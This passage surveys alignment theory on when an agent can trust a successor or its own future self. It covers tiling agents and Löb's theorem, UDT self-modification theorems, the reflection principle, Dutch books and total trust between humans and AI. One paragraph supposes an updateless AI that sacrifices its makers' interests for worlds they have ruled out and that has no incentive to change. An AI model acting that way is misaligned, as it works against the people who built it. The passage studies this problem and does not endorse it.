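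That last requirement is very strong, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the code or another agent could interfere. Soares therefore gives a version that allows for failure. Suppose the parent's default policy is worth 4, the successor's is worth 6, and a failed installation is worth −20. If installation fails 5% of the time, the parent values the attempt at no less than 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 6 = 4.7. This is more than 4, so the parent can go ahead. At a failure rate of 10%, the bound falls to 3.4 and no longer justifies the attempt.

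The 6 in this sum is the value of the successor's default. The successor will probably do better than that, because it departs from its default only when it has proved that it can improve on it. The parent cannot predict those improvements and does not have to. This is a very simplified form of Vingean reflection. Soares's example of a suitable environment is Botworld, a grid-based game in which robots can build and program other robots.

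Agents of this kind are called *meliorizers*. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 LessWrong post, explains that a meliorizer only improves on a fallback policy, while a maximiser finds the best policy available. Researchers had earlier obtained tiling results for *satisficers*, which accept anything above a fixed standard. MIRI concedes that the results cover only limited decision procedures like these, but most theories of rational choice describe maximisers.

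### A number that nobody specifies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted an endless line of successors that do not grow weaker. One of their constructions is *parametric polymorphism*, a term from programming for code that works unchanged on many types of data. It adds to T a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number that T never identifies. In a simple version, T has this additional rule for every statement φ:

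If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Löb's theorem prevents T from inferring φ from the fact that T proves φ. The inference here avoids the theorem because its conclusion is about κ − 1 and so differs slightly from what T proved.

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. The parent knows that its successor will act one step from now, and only with a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after that. The rule lets the parent conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 of those steps. It can check the present step itself, which brings the total to κ. The parent has therefore met its own standard and can approve the successor. The successor uses the same theory and standard, so it can approve the next agent in the same way.

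A comment on the 2014 post explains that agents of this type can always tile. They never discover anything about κ, so no agent can stop the line by finding that κ has run out.

This approach restricts the goals such agents can have. Anything T proves about κ must hold for every value of κ, including 0. An agent can reasonably try to prove "Nothing will go wrong for κ steps" under that condition, but not "I will press the button within κ steps", which for κ = 0 is true only if the agent presses the button now. In the simple version, then, an agent avoids the procrastination paradox but cannot leave a task to a later self merely because it trusts that self. It can delegate avoiding harm more easily than getting something done.

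### Acting on less than a proof of safety

Another approach changes what counts as permission to act. Weaver's machine could not act on its assistant's report because it had □A and needed A. Weaver shows that letting it act on □A as well would not be enough. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. It might also need to know that something is true of every number n, when it can prove only that T has a separate proof for each n.

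His solution uses the idea of an *assertible* statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. J(A) means that A is assertible. Weaver's axioms include A → J(A) but not J(A) → A, because adding the second would lead to a contradiction. They also drop the usual assumption that J(A) must be either true or false. A theory with these axioms can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds the rule that whenever A permits an action, so does J(A). The machine can now act on its assistant's report, since it can infer J(A) from □A. His approach also resolves the other two cases.

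A successor that acts for itself is harder to handle, because the parent has to approve every judgement it might ever make. Weaver's easy solution is to use the successor only to prove theorems and never let it act. The equivalent for a machine that modifies itself is to prevent it from changing some of its own code. His other solution lets the successor act but has the parent prove only that success is assertible to some degree κ₁. This means it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κ₁ times. The successor needs only degree κ₂, which is one lower, and the next agent needs κ₃. The degrees have to keep decreasing forever, which is impossible with ordinary whole numbers. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has any standard solution.

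James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) takes a related approach, in which the agent proves that proofs of safety will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. This makes the agent's task easier because it no longer has to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe".

But if the agent does not take that step, its designers must, or the proofs give no reassurance. Weaver's paper gives them some grounds for doing so. It proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, his system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible to any degree. This helps people who already believe the theory is sound, as most mathematicians believe PA is. They are in a better position than the machine because they are not confined to T.

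### Logics in which the theorem fails

Ahrenbach removes one step from the proof of Löb's theorem. The proof would still work if □ meant "the agent believes" or "the agent knows", as long as the agent's beliefs obey certain rules and the agent can consider sentences about itself. One of these rules, *positive introspection*, corresponds to line 4 of the proof. It requires an agent that believes something to also believe that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that several of the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief satisfy all the rules and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. He proposes two logics without positive introspection, in which Löb's theorem does not follow.

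These logics do not help with successors, and Ahrenbach does not claim they do. For an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T, line 4 is a fact of arithmetic, so a designer cannot leave it out. Both logics also keep the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves, a form of logical omniscience that Vingean reflection cannot assume.

Knowledge raises a further difficulty because, in these logics, whatever an agent knows is true. The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" then leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states. The logic has therefore proved the sentence, and by the rule the agent knows it. Philosophers call this the *knower paradox*, and it does not depend on positive introspection. Ahrenbach's account of belief avoids the paradox, but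 his account of knowledge does not if agents can form such sentences, as he insists they can.

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid Löb's theorem altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, but adds that he did not show that such agents tile.

### Which of the three cases the results describe

The proof-based results use the same mathematics for an AI that improves itself as for one that builds another. Weaver notes that the same issues arise whether a machine hands over to a second agent or changes its own source code. In Soares's model, the successor is a program that the parent writes into some part of the world, and the proof does not depend on whether the parent still exists afterwards. This is good evidence for Garrabrant's view that an embedded agent's later self is just another part of its environment, at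 least for agents whose goals are written down and that can read all the code involved.

Humans who delegate to AI do not fit the model. They have no fixed axioms, no formal statement of what they want and, in most cases, no way to prove much about the system they are using. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research plan that predates the idea of robust delegation, reflected this difference. It listed Vingean reflection, decision theory, logical uncertainty and realistic world-models as problems in designing reliable agents, and covered how to specify human values in a separate chapter.

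The results matter indirectly to people. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, present the subject as one aspect of keeping AI aligned with human interests. They want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even when those versions are far more intelligent than it is. A solution would help people only if they had given the first AI the right goals.

A more modest use of proof may suit humans better. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in software verification and language models has made it worth requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification. If people install the proof checker and the system cannot alter it, the system never has to establish that its own reasoning is sound, because the people who chose the checker have already decided to trust it. This is close to Weaver's suggestion of putting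 part of the code out of reach, and it has the same drawback that the checker never improves. Such proofs can also cover only properties that somebody has defined, such as never writing outside the program's own memory. Nobody has yet defined what it means for a modified program to still have the goals we want.

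## Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility avoids the Löbian obstacle because it only has to compare its options, whereas an agent that acts only on proof has to prove that nothing its successor does will ever be unsafe. The agent that maximises expected utility can therefore rely on a successor that will sometimes fail, as long as every alternative looks worse.

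Demski came to prefer this approach. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), his call for people to work with him on tiling, he wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian one. Results based on probability seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought that trying to prove every single action safe was the wrong aim. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true. (Of all the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of nobody but himself who still did.)

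Researchers had started with logic because it had good tools for letting a theory refer to itself, while probability theory had none. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein later developed such tools for probability theory at MIRI. Their *reflective oracles* allow an agent to hold beliefs about itself and about agents like it, but only by assuming that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with that power can foresee exactly what its successor will do, so it does not need Vingean reflection.

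### Two selves with the same goal

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an old argument that an agent which maximises expected utility should not want to change its utility function, because a later self with different goals would achieve less of what the present one values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) turns the argument into a theorem. The theorem holds only if the agent can predict how a modification will affect its later behaviour, which an initial agent cannot do for a successor more capable than itself. The argument also covers only the agent's goal, so it does not show that the agent will trust its later self, because two selves with the same goal can still disagree about what to do.

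Vladimir Nesov published the thought experiment *Counterfactual mugging* in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, and the two standard theories of rational choice both recommend refusing. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action would bring about, and *evidential decision theory* treats an action as evidence about what the world is like. An agent that follows either theory and can rewire itself the night before has a reason to force its later self to pay. So it does not trust its later self, even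 though the two share a utility function and the later one knows more.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent with this flaw would not simply repair itself, at least if it approximates causal decision theory. It would keep modifying itself without arriving at a satisfactory way of making decisions.

UDT, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason for the repair. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance, so it pays the $10 without having to be forced. In the version that Dai worked out a year later, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy π, which assigns an action to every possible observation:

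chosen policy = the π with the highest E(U | my policy is π).

The expectation E uses the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything. The agent can still respond to evidence because, as *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out, it can decide in advance to make a later action depend on what it has learned by then, if its prior favours doing so.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues give an example in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some trial tosses. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate h, the chance of heads, and pay if h is below 10/11, because 100(1 − h) is then more than 10h. If the payment depends instead on what the agent would do across all the trial tosses it might have seen, the agent should treat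 the coin as fair and pay regardless of what the tosses showed.

However, nothing an agent using UDT sees will change the prior it acts on. Suppose that Omega returns every week with the same offer, always based on the same coin toss. The expected-utility calculation is the same each time, so an agent that saw heads pays $10 a week forever for the sake of a world in which the coin landed tails. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong article, acknowledges that UDT in some senses does not learn, and describes attempts to let some of the probabilities change without updating fully on evidence.

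The makers of such an agent know a good deal about which world they live in. If they give it a broad prior that includes many strange worlds, it may sacrifice their interests for benefits in worlds they have already ruled out. It would also have no incentive to change, since this behaviour makes it stable.

### The price of a complete plan

Choosing a whole policy takes a lot of computation. If an agent makes ten yes/no observations and then chooses between two actions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories. A policy picks an action for each history, so there are 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. An agent that waits until it has made its observations has only two actions to compare. When the histories don't affect each other, an agent choosing a policy can pick the action for each one separately. But in problems like counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do in one history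 affects what it receives in another.

The difficulty is worse for an agent that also learns by thinking. Suppose Omega consults the trillionth binary digit of π instead of tossing a coin. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half. To be updateless about logic, the agent has to keep acting as its earlier self would have wanted, even after it works out the digit.

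Garrabrant's 2017 post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* treats the later self as a stronger agent to which the earlier self delegates, because the earlier self cannot plan for everything it might later prove. He argues that the two selves can avoid conflict only if one "center of control" governs both. This center must be simple enough for the agent to follow at the start, and the far more powerful later self must keep working on the center's behalf.

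It is not obvious that the later self should accept the arrangement. According to Demski and colleagues, an agent that has barely begun to think can believe almost anything, so the commitments it would have wanted are more or less arbitrary. The later self would be like an adult who had to keep every promise she would have wanted to make at the age of four.

### A short proof of self-trust

*Understanding Trust* contains the first published tiling theorem for UDT. Under the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different moments, or a human and an AI. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available. Someone who can only modify a machine by smashing it "trusts" a mediocre machine as long as it is better than a smashed one, so the definition does not guarantee that the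 trusted agent is any good.

Demski and colleagues define the *effective policy*, eff(π), to compare policies that include self-modification with those that do not. Suppose that under policy π a robot uses a soldering iron on Monday to rewire itself so that it will refuse to pay on Tuesday. Under eff(π), the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron on Monday, then chooses to refuse on Tuesday. Its behaviour looks the same to an outside observer in both cases.

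The theorem also assumes *Policy Fairness*, which means that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some such assumption is necessary, because a world could otherwise punish agents just for staying as they are.

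The theorem states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π.
2. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative without self-modification.

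Policy Fairness is a stronger condition than it looks. The 2016 paper on self-modification mentions changes that make an agent compute faster while behaving in essentially the same way. Greater speed is among the best reasons to rewrite a program, but it brings no benefit in a fair world. An AI is also not in a fair world if its developers inspect its code and switch it off when they dislike how it reasons. Because the theorem rules out only a strict preference, it leaves the agent indifferent between modifying itself and behaving as if it had. A small benefit that the model omits could then lead the agent to modify itself.

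Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with UDT 1.1 for a different reason. They hold that a tiling result should allow for an initial agent that cannot predict what its successor will do, a requirement they call the Vingean Principle. UDT 1.1 settles every action in one enormous calculation, so the successor has no decisions left that the initial agent would need to trust it to make.

### Choosing one action at a time

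UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, is more promising in this respect. It still uses the prior, but it chooses an action only for the observation o that it has actually made:

chosen action at o = the a with the highest E(U | I do a at o).

The agent may be uncertain about what it would do after other observations, so it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

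Suppose the agent's other self presses green with probability q, and the agent's own choice is no evidence about what the other self will do. Green is then worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red whenever q is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore do so both times and get $5, although it knows that $10 was available. It would have good reason to rewire itself, either to press green next time or to use UDT 1.1.

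The theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. This requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each action in it must also look at least as good as the action the agent would actually take. The button example violates this, because pressing green both times is the better policy, but switching only one press to green looks like a mistake.

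Given both assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose that at some observation it did strictly prefer a self-modifying action to all others. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the action the effective policy assigns to that observation looks at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying one. But that action involves no self-modification, which contradicts the supposed preference.

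The paper itself criticises this theorem severely. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and nothing about how it makes decisions explains why it should believe this.

### Faith in a choice not yet made

A further theorem in the paper tries to supply the explanation. The agent is certain that its later self will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but it need not know which action the rule will select. Leaving out some detail, the proof is a chain of comparisons:

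value of forcing a particular later action
= value of the later self taking that action anyway
≤ value of the best particular later action
≤ value of "whatever the later self finds to be best"
= value of leaving the later self alone.

The opening equality is a more detailed fairness assumption, and the line after it is true by definition. The closing equality combines the agent's knowledge of its own rule with an assumption that its present and later choices do not get in each other's way. The remaining step, from the best particular action to "whatever the later self finds to be best", is an assumption called *Faith in Joint Argmax*. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that scores highest.)

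Suppose the agent estimates that the best instruction it could impose on its later self is worth 7. Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to expect at least 7 from letting the later self choose. If it allowed for the later self's mistakes and expected only 6, it would prefer to impose the instruction. Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

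The theorem has other limits, which the paper acknowledges. It covers only self-modifications that change one of the agent's responses and cannot force further modifications, whereas an AI that retrains itself changes a vast number of responses at once. The paper predicts that later work can relax this restriction but not remove it, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change and so cannot learn how good the change is.

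The faith need not be perfect. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online note, points out that the proof uses this assumption only once, so an error in it carries over unchanged to the conclusion. In the example, an agent that expects 6 where it should expect 7 can gain at most 1 by modifying itself. This step is easy to check, but the note's more ambitious claims about how the error shrinks as the agent learns need independent review. An agent that always takes the best option will modify itself for even a small expected gain, so the result limits its incentive to change but does not prevent the change.

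### Agents that are still working things out

Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to value a choice as accurately as if it had already worked that choice out, and the proof also relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues link both weaknesses to a failure to account for a real agent's limited computing power. The usual starting point for a more realistic account is *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices may be wrong, but no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

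*Seeking Collaborators* starts from a limited tiling result that Sam Eisenstat proved for agents of this type. His agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and can refer to a record of its past choices. At any time, it could let another efficient program choose for it over a fixed number of steps. Eisenstat showed that as the agent learns, the benefit it expects from doing so shrinks to zero or becomes negative.

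The result depends on an assumption similar to Faith in Joint Argmax. In the long run, the agent must expect as much utility from "I will choose an action" as from the particular action it rates highest, even if part of its past had gone differently. There is little reason to expect this, since the agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes. This problem is especially serious when an agent is considering rewriting its own code, which it may never have done before.

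The proof also works only for rival programs whose actions the agent can calculate in advance. It therefore shows that the agent will prefer itself to a program it can fully simulate, but it does not cover programs as powerful as the agent, or the more powerful ones that robust delegation is about.

Eisenstat's agent gains trust one step at a time, and the number of steps has to stay fixed. For example, a swimmer may be sure that she would reach a distant island if she kept swimming, but stay on the beach because she is not sure that she would keep swimming. The further away the island is, the more confident she must be in each stroke. The agent also cannot rely on a later self's opinion about the best action if that self has discarded information that the present self has.

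Finally, the result assumes that the agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on what somebody predicts it will do. This excludes counterfactual mugging and most of the other problems that led people to UDT. The result also does not hold in a world that simulates the original agent and penalises whatever it would have done, because such a world gives the agent a reason to become a different agent.

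### When any action might damage the agent

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class and assumes they always work as intended. The division is less clear for real agents, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking down a wet staircase as well as with a soldering iron. *Communication & Trust*, which Demski wrote later in 2025, therefore assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This suits an embedded agent better, because anything it does to its surroundings may also affect the matter it is made of.

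The idea for the paper came from Garrabrant. According to Demski's working notes on GitHub (abramdemski, 2025), Garrabrant heard him give a talk on the earlier theorems and suggested improving them with "communication" between instances of a UDT agent. Demski considers the result an incremental improvement.

In *Coherent Care* (2026), he is more explicit about UDT's drawbacks. He defends it against causal and evidential decision theory but notes that it works only if someone supplies a prior, whereas those theories need only the agent's present beliefs and options. He thinks this is a serious drawback for questions of trust between humans and AI systems, which may not describe the world in the same terms. It is also unclear what a real agent's prior would be, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.

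Demski now gives decision theory a lower priority. His profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, describes a model with two logical inductors that update on what they learn, and presents it as a step closer to what happens in AI companies (*Abram Demski*). One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other represents the progress of AI. The problem is to work out when the human inductor should trust the AI inductor's beliefs.

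## Trusting one's own future beliefs

Demski's question about when one inductor should trust another has an older counterpart in philosophy, which concerns a single person at two different times. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future selves as experts. His rule, the *reflection principle*, is about *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). If Cr₀ is a person's credence now and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time, the principle requires that for any claim A and any number r:

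Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

An agent's credence in a claim A should be r on the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r. Her current credence in A should therefore equal the average of her possible future credences, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold it.

Suppose a woman plans to read the weather forecast tomorrow morning. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it will leave her 80% confident of rain and a 75% chance that it will leave her 20% confident. This evening, her credence in rain should then be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. If it were 0.6, she would expect the forecast to lower it on average, and she might as well lower it to 0.35 now.

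### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she will wake up with a credence of 0.6 in rain. She also thinks her morning self is too cautious, so on the supposition that this happens, her credence in rain is 0.8. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets:

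1. In the evening, she pays $80 for a ticket that is worth $100 if it rains. If her morning credence is anything other than 0.6, the bookmaker cancels the sale and refunds her.
2. Also in the evening, she bets $10 at even odds that her morning credence will be 0.6.
3. In the morning, if her credence is 0.6, she sells the ticket back for $60, which is what she now thinks it is worth.

If she wakes up with a credence of 0.6, she loses $20 on the ticket and wins $10 on the side bet. Otherwise she gets her refund and loses the side bet. She is $10 poorer in either case, whether or not it rains.

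*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general version. Let n be the agent's credence in A on the supposition that her later credence will be r, and let d be her probability for that supposition. For each dollar the ticket could pay, the bets bring her d(r − n), whatever happens. This is a loss if r is less than n. If r is greater than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet and she still loses. She avoids a sure loss only if r = n, as the reflection principle requires.

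Critics of the argument cannot simply dismiss bets made at different times, because philosophers use almost the same bets to defend *conditioning*, the standard rule for learning from evidence. After learning evidence E, an agent that conditions sets its credence in A to its old credence in A given E, which is Cr₀(A and E) / Cr₀(E). *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) credits the philosopher David Lewis with proving that a bookmaker can exploit an agent that uses any other rule. However, the same method also seems to support conclusions that it should not.

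### A drug, a dinner and a road

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she will take it tomorrow is also certain that she will then be 99% confident she can fly. The reflection principle implies that she should be 99% confident of this today, even though taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

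William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal. You will remember only that you had spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Under the reflection principle, you should adopt that credence now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

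In an example from Frank Arntzenius, two roads lead to the city of Shangri-La, one through the mountains and one by the sea. Monks toss a fair coin to decide which road you take. If you go by the sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains when you arrive. If you go through the mountains, they will leave your memories alone. Suppose you are on the mountain road and can see where you are. You know that after you arrive, your credence that you came this way will drop to one half, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea. Your later self will know less than you do now, even though nobody will have drugged you or damaged your memory.

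People disagree about whether that drop in confidence would be a mistake. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* uses the story to examine whether a person's beliefs should depend only on the evidence she has now or also on evidence she had earlier. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a traveller who can choose in advance how her beliefs will change at the gate. He argues that if she wants accurate beliefs, she should plan to remain confident that she came through the mountains. An agent that designs its successor has a similar choice.

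### What the bets reveal

Christensen rejected the betting argument because the earlier and later bets express different sets of beliefs. Today, the person about to take LSQ would sell for $1 a ticket worth $100 if she can fly, and tomorrow she would buy it back for $99. She loses $98, but she has made no mistake today. On his view, she is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree.

Briggs thinks this goes too far. Planning depends on some coherence between a person's earlier and later beliefs, and without it a person would have no reason to object to a policy of changing her mind at random. Briggs distinguishes *incoherence* from *self-doubt*. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because the two cannot both be true, but someone who believes that she holds such a pair of beliefs is only doubting herself, and she may be right. Similarly, someone who breaks the rule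 of conditioning is incoherent over time, while someone who violates the reflection principle merely suspects that she will break that rule. A bookmaker can exploit both people, but the second person's suspicion is reasonable if she is about to take LSQ.

Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, reaches the same conclusion about reflection using a different test. She counts an agent as incoherent only if the bets it accepts would lose money under every interpretation of the claims they are about. By this test, the Dutch books for the basic laws of probability show incoherence, but the one for reflection does not. Mahtani leaves open whether the one for conditioning does.

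Van Fraassen (1995) later defended a generalised version of his principle without relying on Dutch books, partly in reply to critics whose examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the 1984 principle as about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. LSQ would then fall outside its scope.

Briggs states the restriction exactly. Under the *qualified reflection principle*, an agent should follow the original rule if she is certain of two things:

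- She will condition on whatever evidence she receives.
- That evidence will be true.

Briggs derives this from the laws of probability, assuming that the agent knows her own present credences, that she will learn exactly one item from a list of possible total evidence, and that she regards conditioning as the right way to update. If she is certain to condition, the items that would give her a later credence of r in A are those for which her present credence in A, conditional on the item, is r. Her present credence in A, conditional on her later credence being r, is an average of these conditional credences, so it is also r.

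LSQ and the forgotten dinner violate at least one of these conditions, and so does Shangri-La. But hardly anyone is certain of meeting both, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what conditioning on true evidence would have given her. An example from Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), which argues that rationality does not require reflection, illustrates the rule. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will believe him completely, whether he knows or is guessing. If he announces heads, the probability that he is right is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, since a guess has a 50% chance of being correct. Your later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05 and you should correct that credence to 0.95.

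The rule follows from the laws of probability, so it is always valid. Its usefulness depends on how well you can estimate D, which is easier with a magician whose tricks you know than with a successor whose reasoning you cannot follow. D can also be close to zero merely because you have no idea in which direction the later beliefs will be wrong. Briggs calls agreement with the reflection principle in that case something of a lucky coincidence, since it does not come from confidence in the later self's judgement.

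### Free information and better decisions

A future self with better beliefs should also make better decisions. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that makes this precise. It states that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will update on it by conditioning. Let e range over the possible pieces of evidence, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a given e. The two options are worth:

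deciding now: the highest value, over actions a, of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

deciding later: Σ P(e) × the highest value, over actions a, of EU(a | e).

An agent that decides now has to choose the same action for every e. If it waits, it can choose a different action for each e, and at worst it will choose the same one every time, so waiting can't be worse than deciding now.

Suppose the woman with the forecast is planning a party. Holding it outdoors is worth 10 if the weather is dry and −10 if it rains, and holding it indoors is worth 2. This evening, with a credence of 0.35 in rain, she values an outdoor party at 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3, so she would hold it outdoors. If she waits and the forecast raises her credence to 0.8, she will hold it indoors, which is worth 2. If her credence falls to 0.2, she will hold it outdoors, which is worth 6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 =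 5.

Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger connected this result to van Fraassen's reflection principle. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work as showing that, under standard conditions, an agent reflects an expert exactly when she is willing to let the expert make her decisions. Reflection implies willingness to delegate to a later self because an agent who would adopt whatever credences that self turns out to have would also agree with its ranking of the options, and the later self will choose the option it ranks highest.

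The results assume that the future self has the same goals, chooses the option it believes is best and updates correctly on true evidence, and that the present self is certain of all this. They also assume that gathering the evidence doesn't change what the options are worth. Counterfactual mugging violates this last assumption because Omega's payment depends on how the agent would use what it learns about the coin.

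The mathematics does not require the two sets of credences to belong to the same person. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that the credences of a past self are just another source of information. This agrees with Garrabrant's view that an embedded agent's other selves are simply parts of its world. If so, a theory of when to rely on one's future beliefs should also cover when to rely on someone else's.

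### Total trust

The reflection principle rules out deferring to any expert who might be modest, however well informed. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. A future self, for example, can be unsure exactly what its own credences are. Reflection requires you to match the expert's opinions exactly when you suppose what they are. But if you suppose that they are a particular set ρ, you are certain that they are ρ, and a modest expert with those opinions is not, so you cannot match it exactly.

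A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose the world is in state a or state b, and you give each a probability of one half. In a, the expert is 80% confident of b, and in b it is 80% confident of a. If you and the expert both learned what its opinions were, you would both work out the true state, so you can satisfy the repaired principle. But if you let the expert bet for you without learning this, it will always bet on the wrong state.

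Their own proposal is that deferring to someone's opinions means preferring to let them make your decisions. They call the condition on beliefs that this requires *total trust*. Let E(X) be the other agent's expectation of a quantity X, whatever it turns out to be, and let E_π be yours. You totally trust the other agent if, for every quantity X and every number t:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

If you learn only that the other agent expects a field to yield at least 5 tonnes, you should also expect at least 5 tonnes. The rule allows you to expect more, so it is compatible with modest experts, whose high estimates can themselves be further evidence that the quantity is high.

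Dorst and colleagues prove that, given shared values, you totally trust another agent exactly when you would never prefer to make any decision yourself rather than hand it over, though you may sometimes be indifferent. Suppose you lack this trust because, on learning that the agent expects a gamble to pay at least 5, you would expect it to pay only 3. The agent must choose between the gamble and a fixed sum slightly below 5, close enough that it will take the gamble only when it expects at least 5. You expect the gamble to pay an average of 3 in those cases, so you would rather keep the decision and take the fixed sum every time. The converse proof starts from a decision you would rather keep and constructs a quantity on which you do not trust the agent.

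Trusting the agent's probabilities is not enough to justify letting it decide for you. Dorst had proposed a similar condition that covered only the probabilities of claims, including probabilities conditional on other claims, and had conjectured that it would be sufficient. A computer-assisted search found a counterexample. A bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in three possible states, to which you give probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. Its expected value for you is −0.26, so you would decline it. The other agent meets Dorst's condition, but its own probabilities give the bet an expected value of 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, so it will accept the bet in all three.

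Total trust is also connected to the betting argument. If you do not prefer to leave decisions to your later self, a bookmaker can guarantee that you lose by offering you one set of options now and another later, each including not betting. If you do prefer it, no such pair of offers can give you even an expected loss. In this form, the argument supports trusting your later self's decisions, which does not always require matching its credences. Someone who expects to take LSQ can still lose money this way, but on Briggs's account that reveals only reasonable self-doubt.

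### A two-state example

Herrmann and colleagues apply the theorem to humans who delegate to AI. In their example, the world is in state a or state b, and the human gives each a probability of 0.5. One option is worth 1 in a and −1 in b, and the other is worth the reverse. The table gives the AI's credences and the value it expects from each option.

| True state | AI's credence in a | AI's credence in b | First option | Second option | AI's choice | Result |
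|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | First | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Second | 1 |

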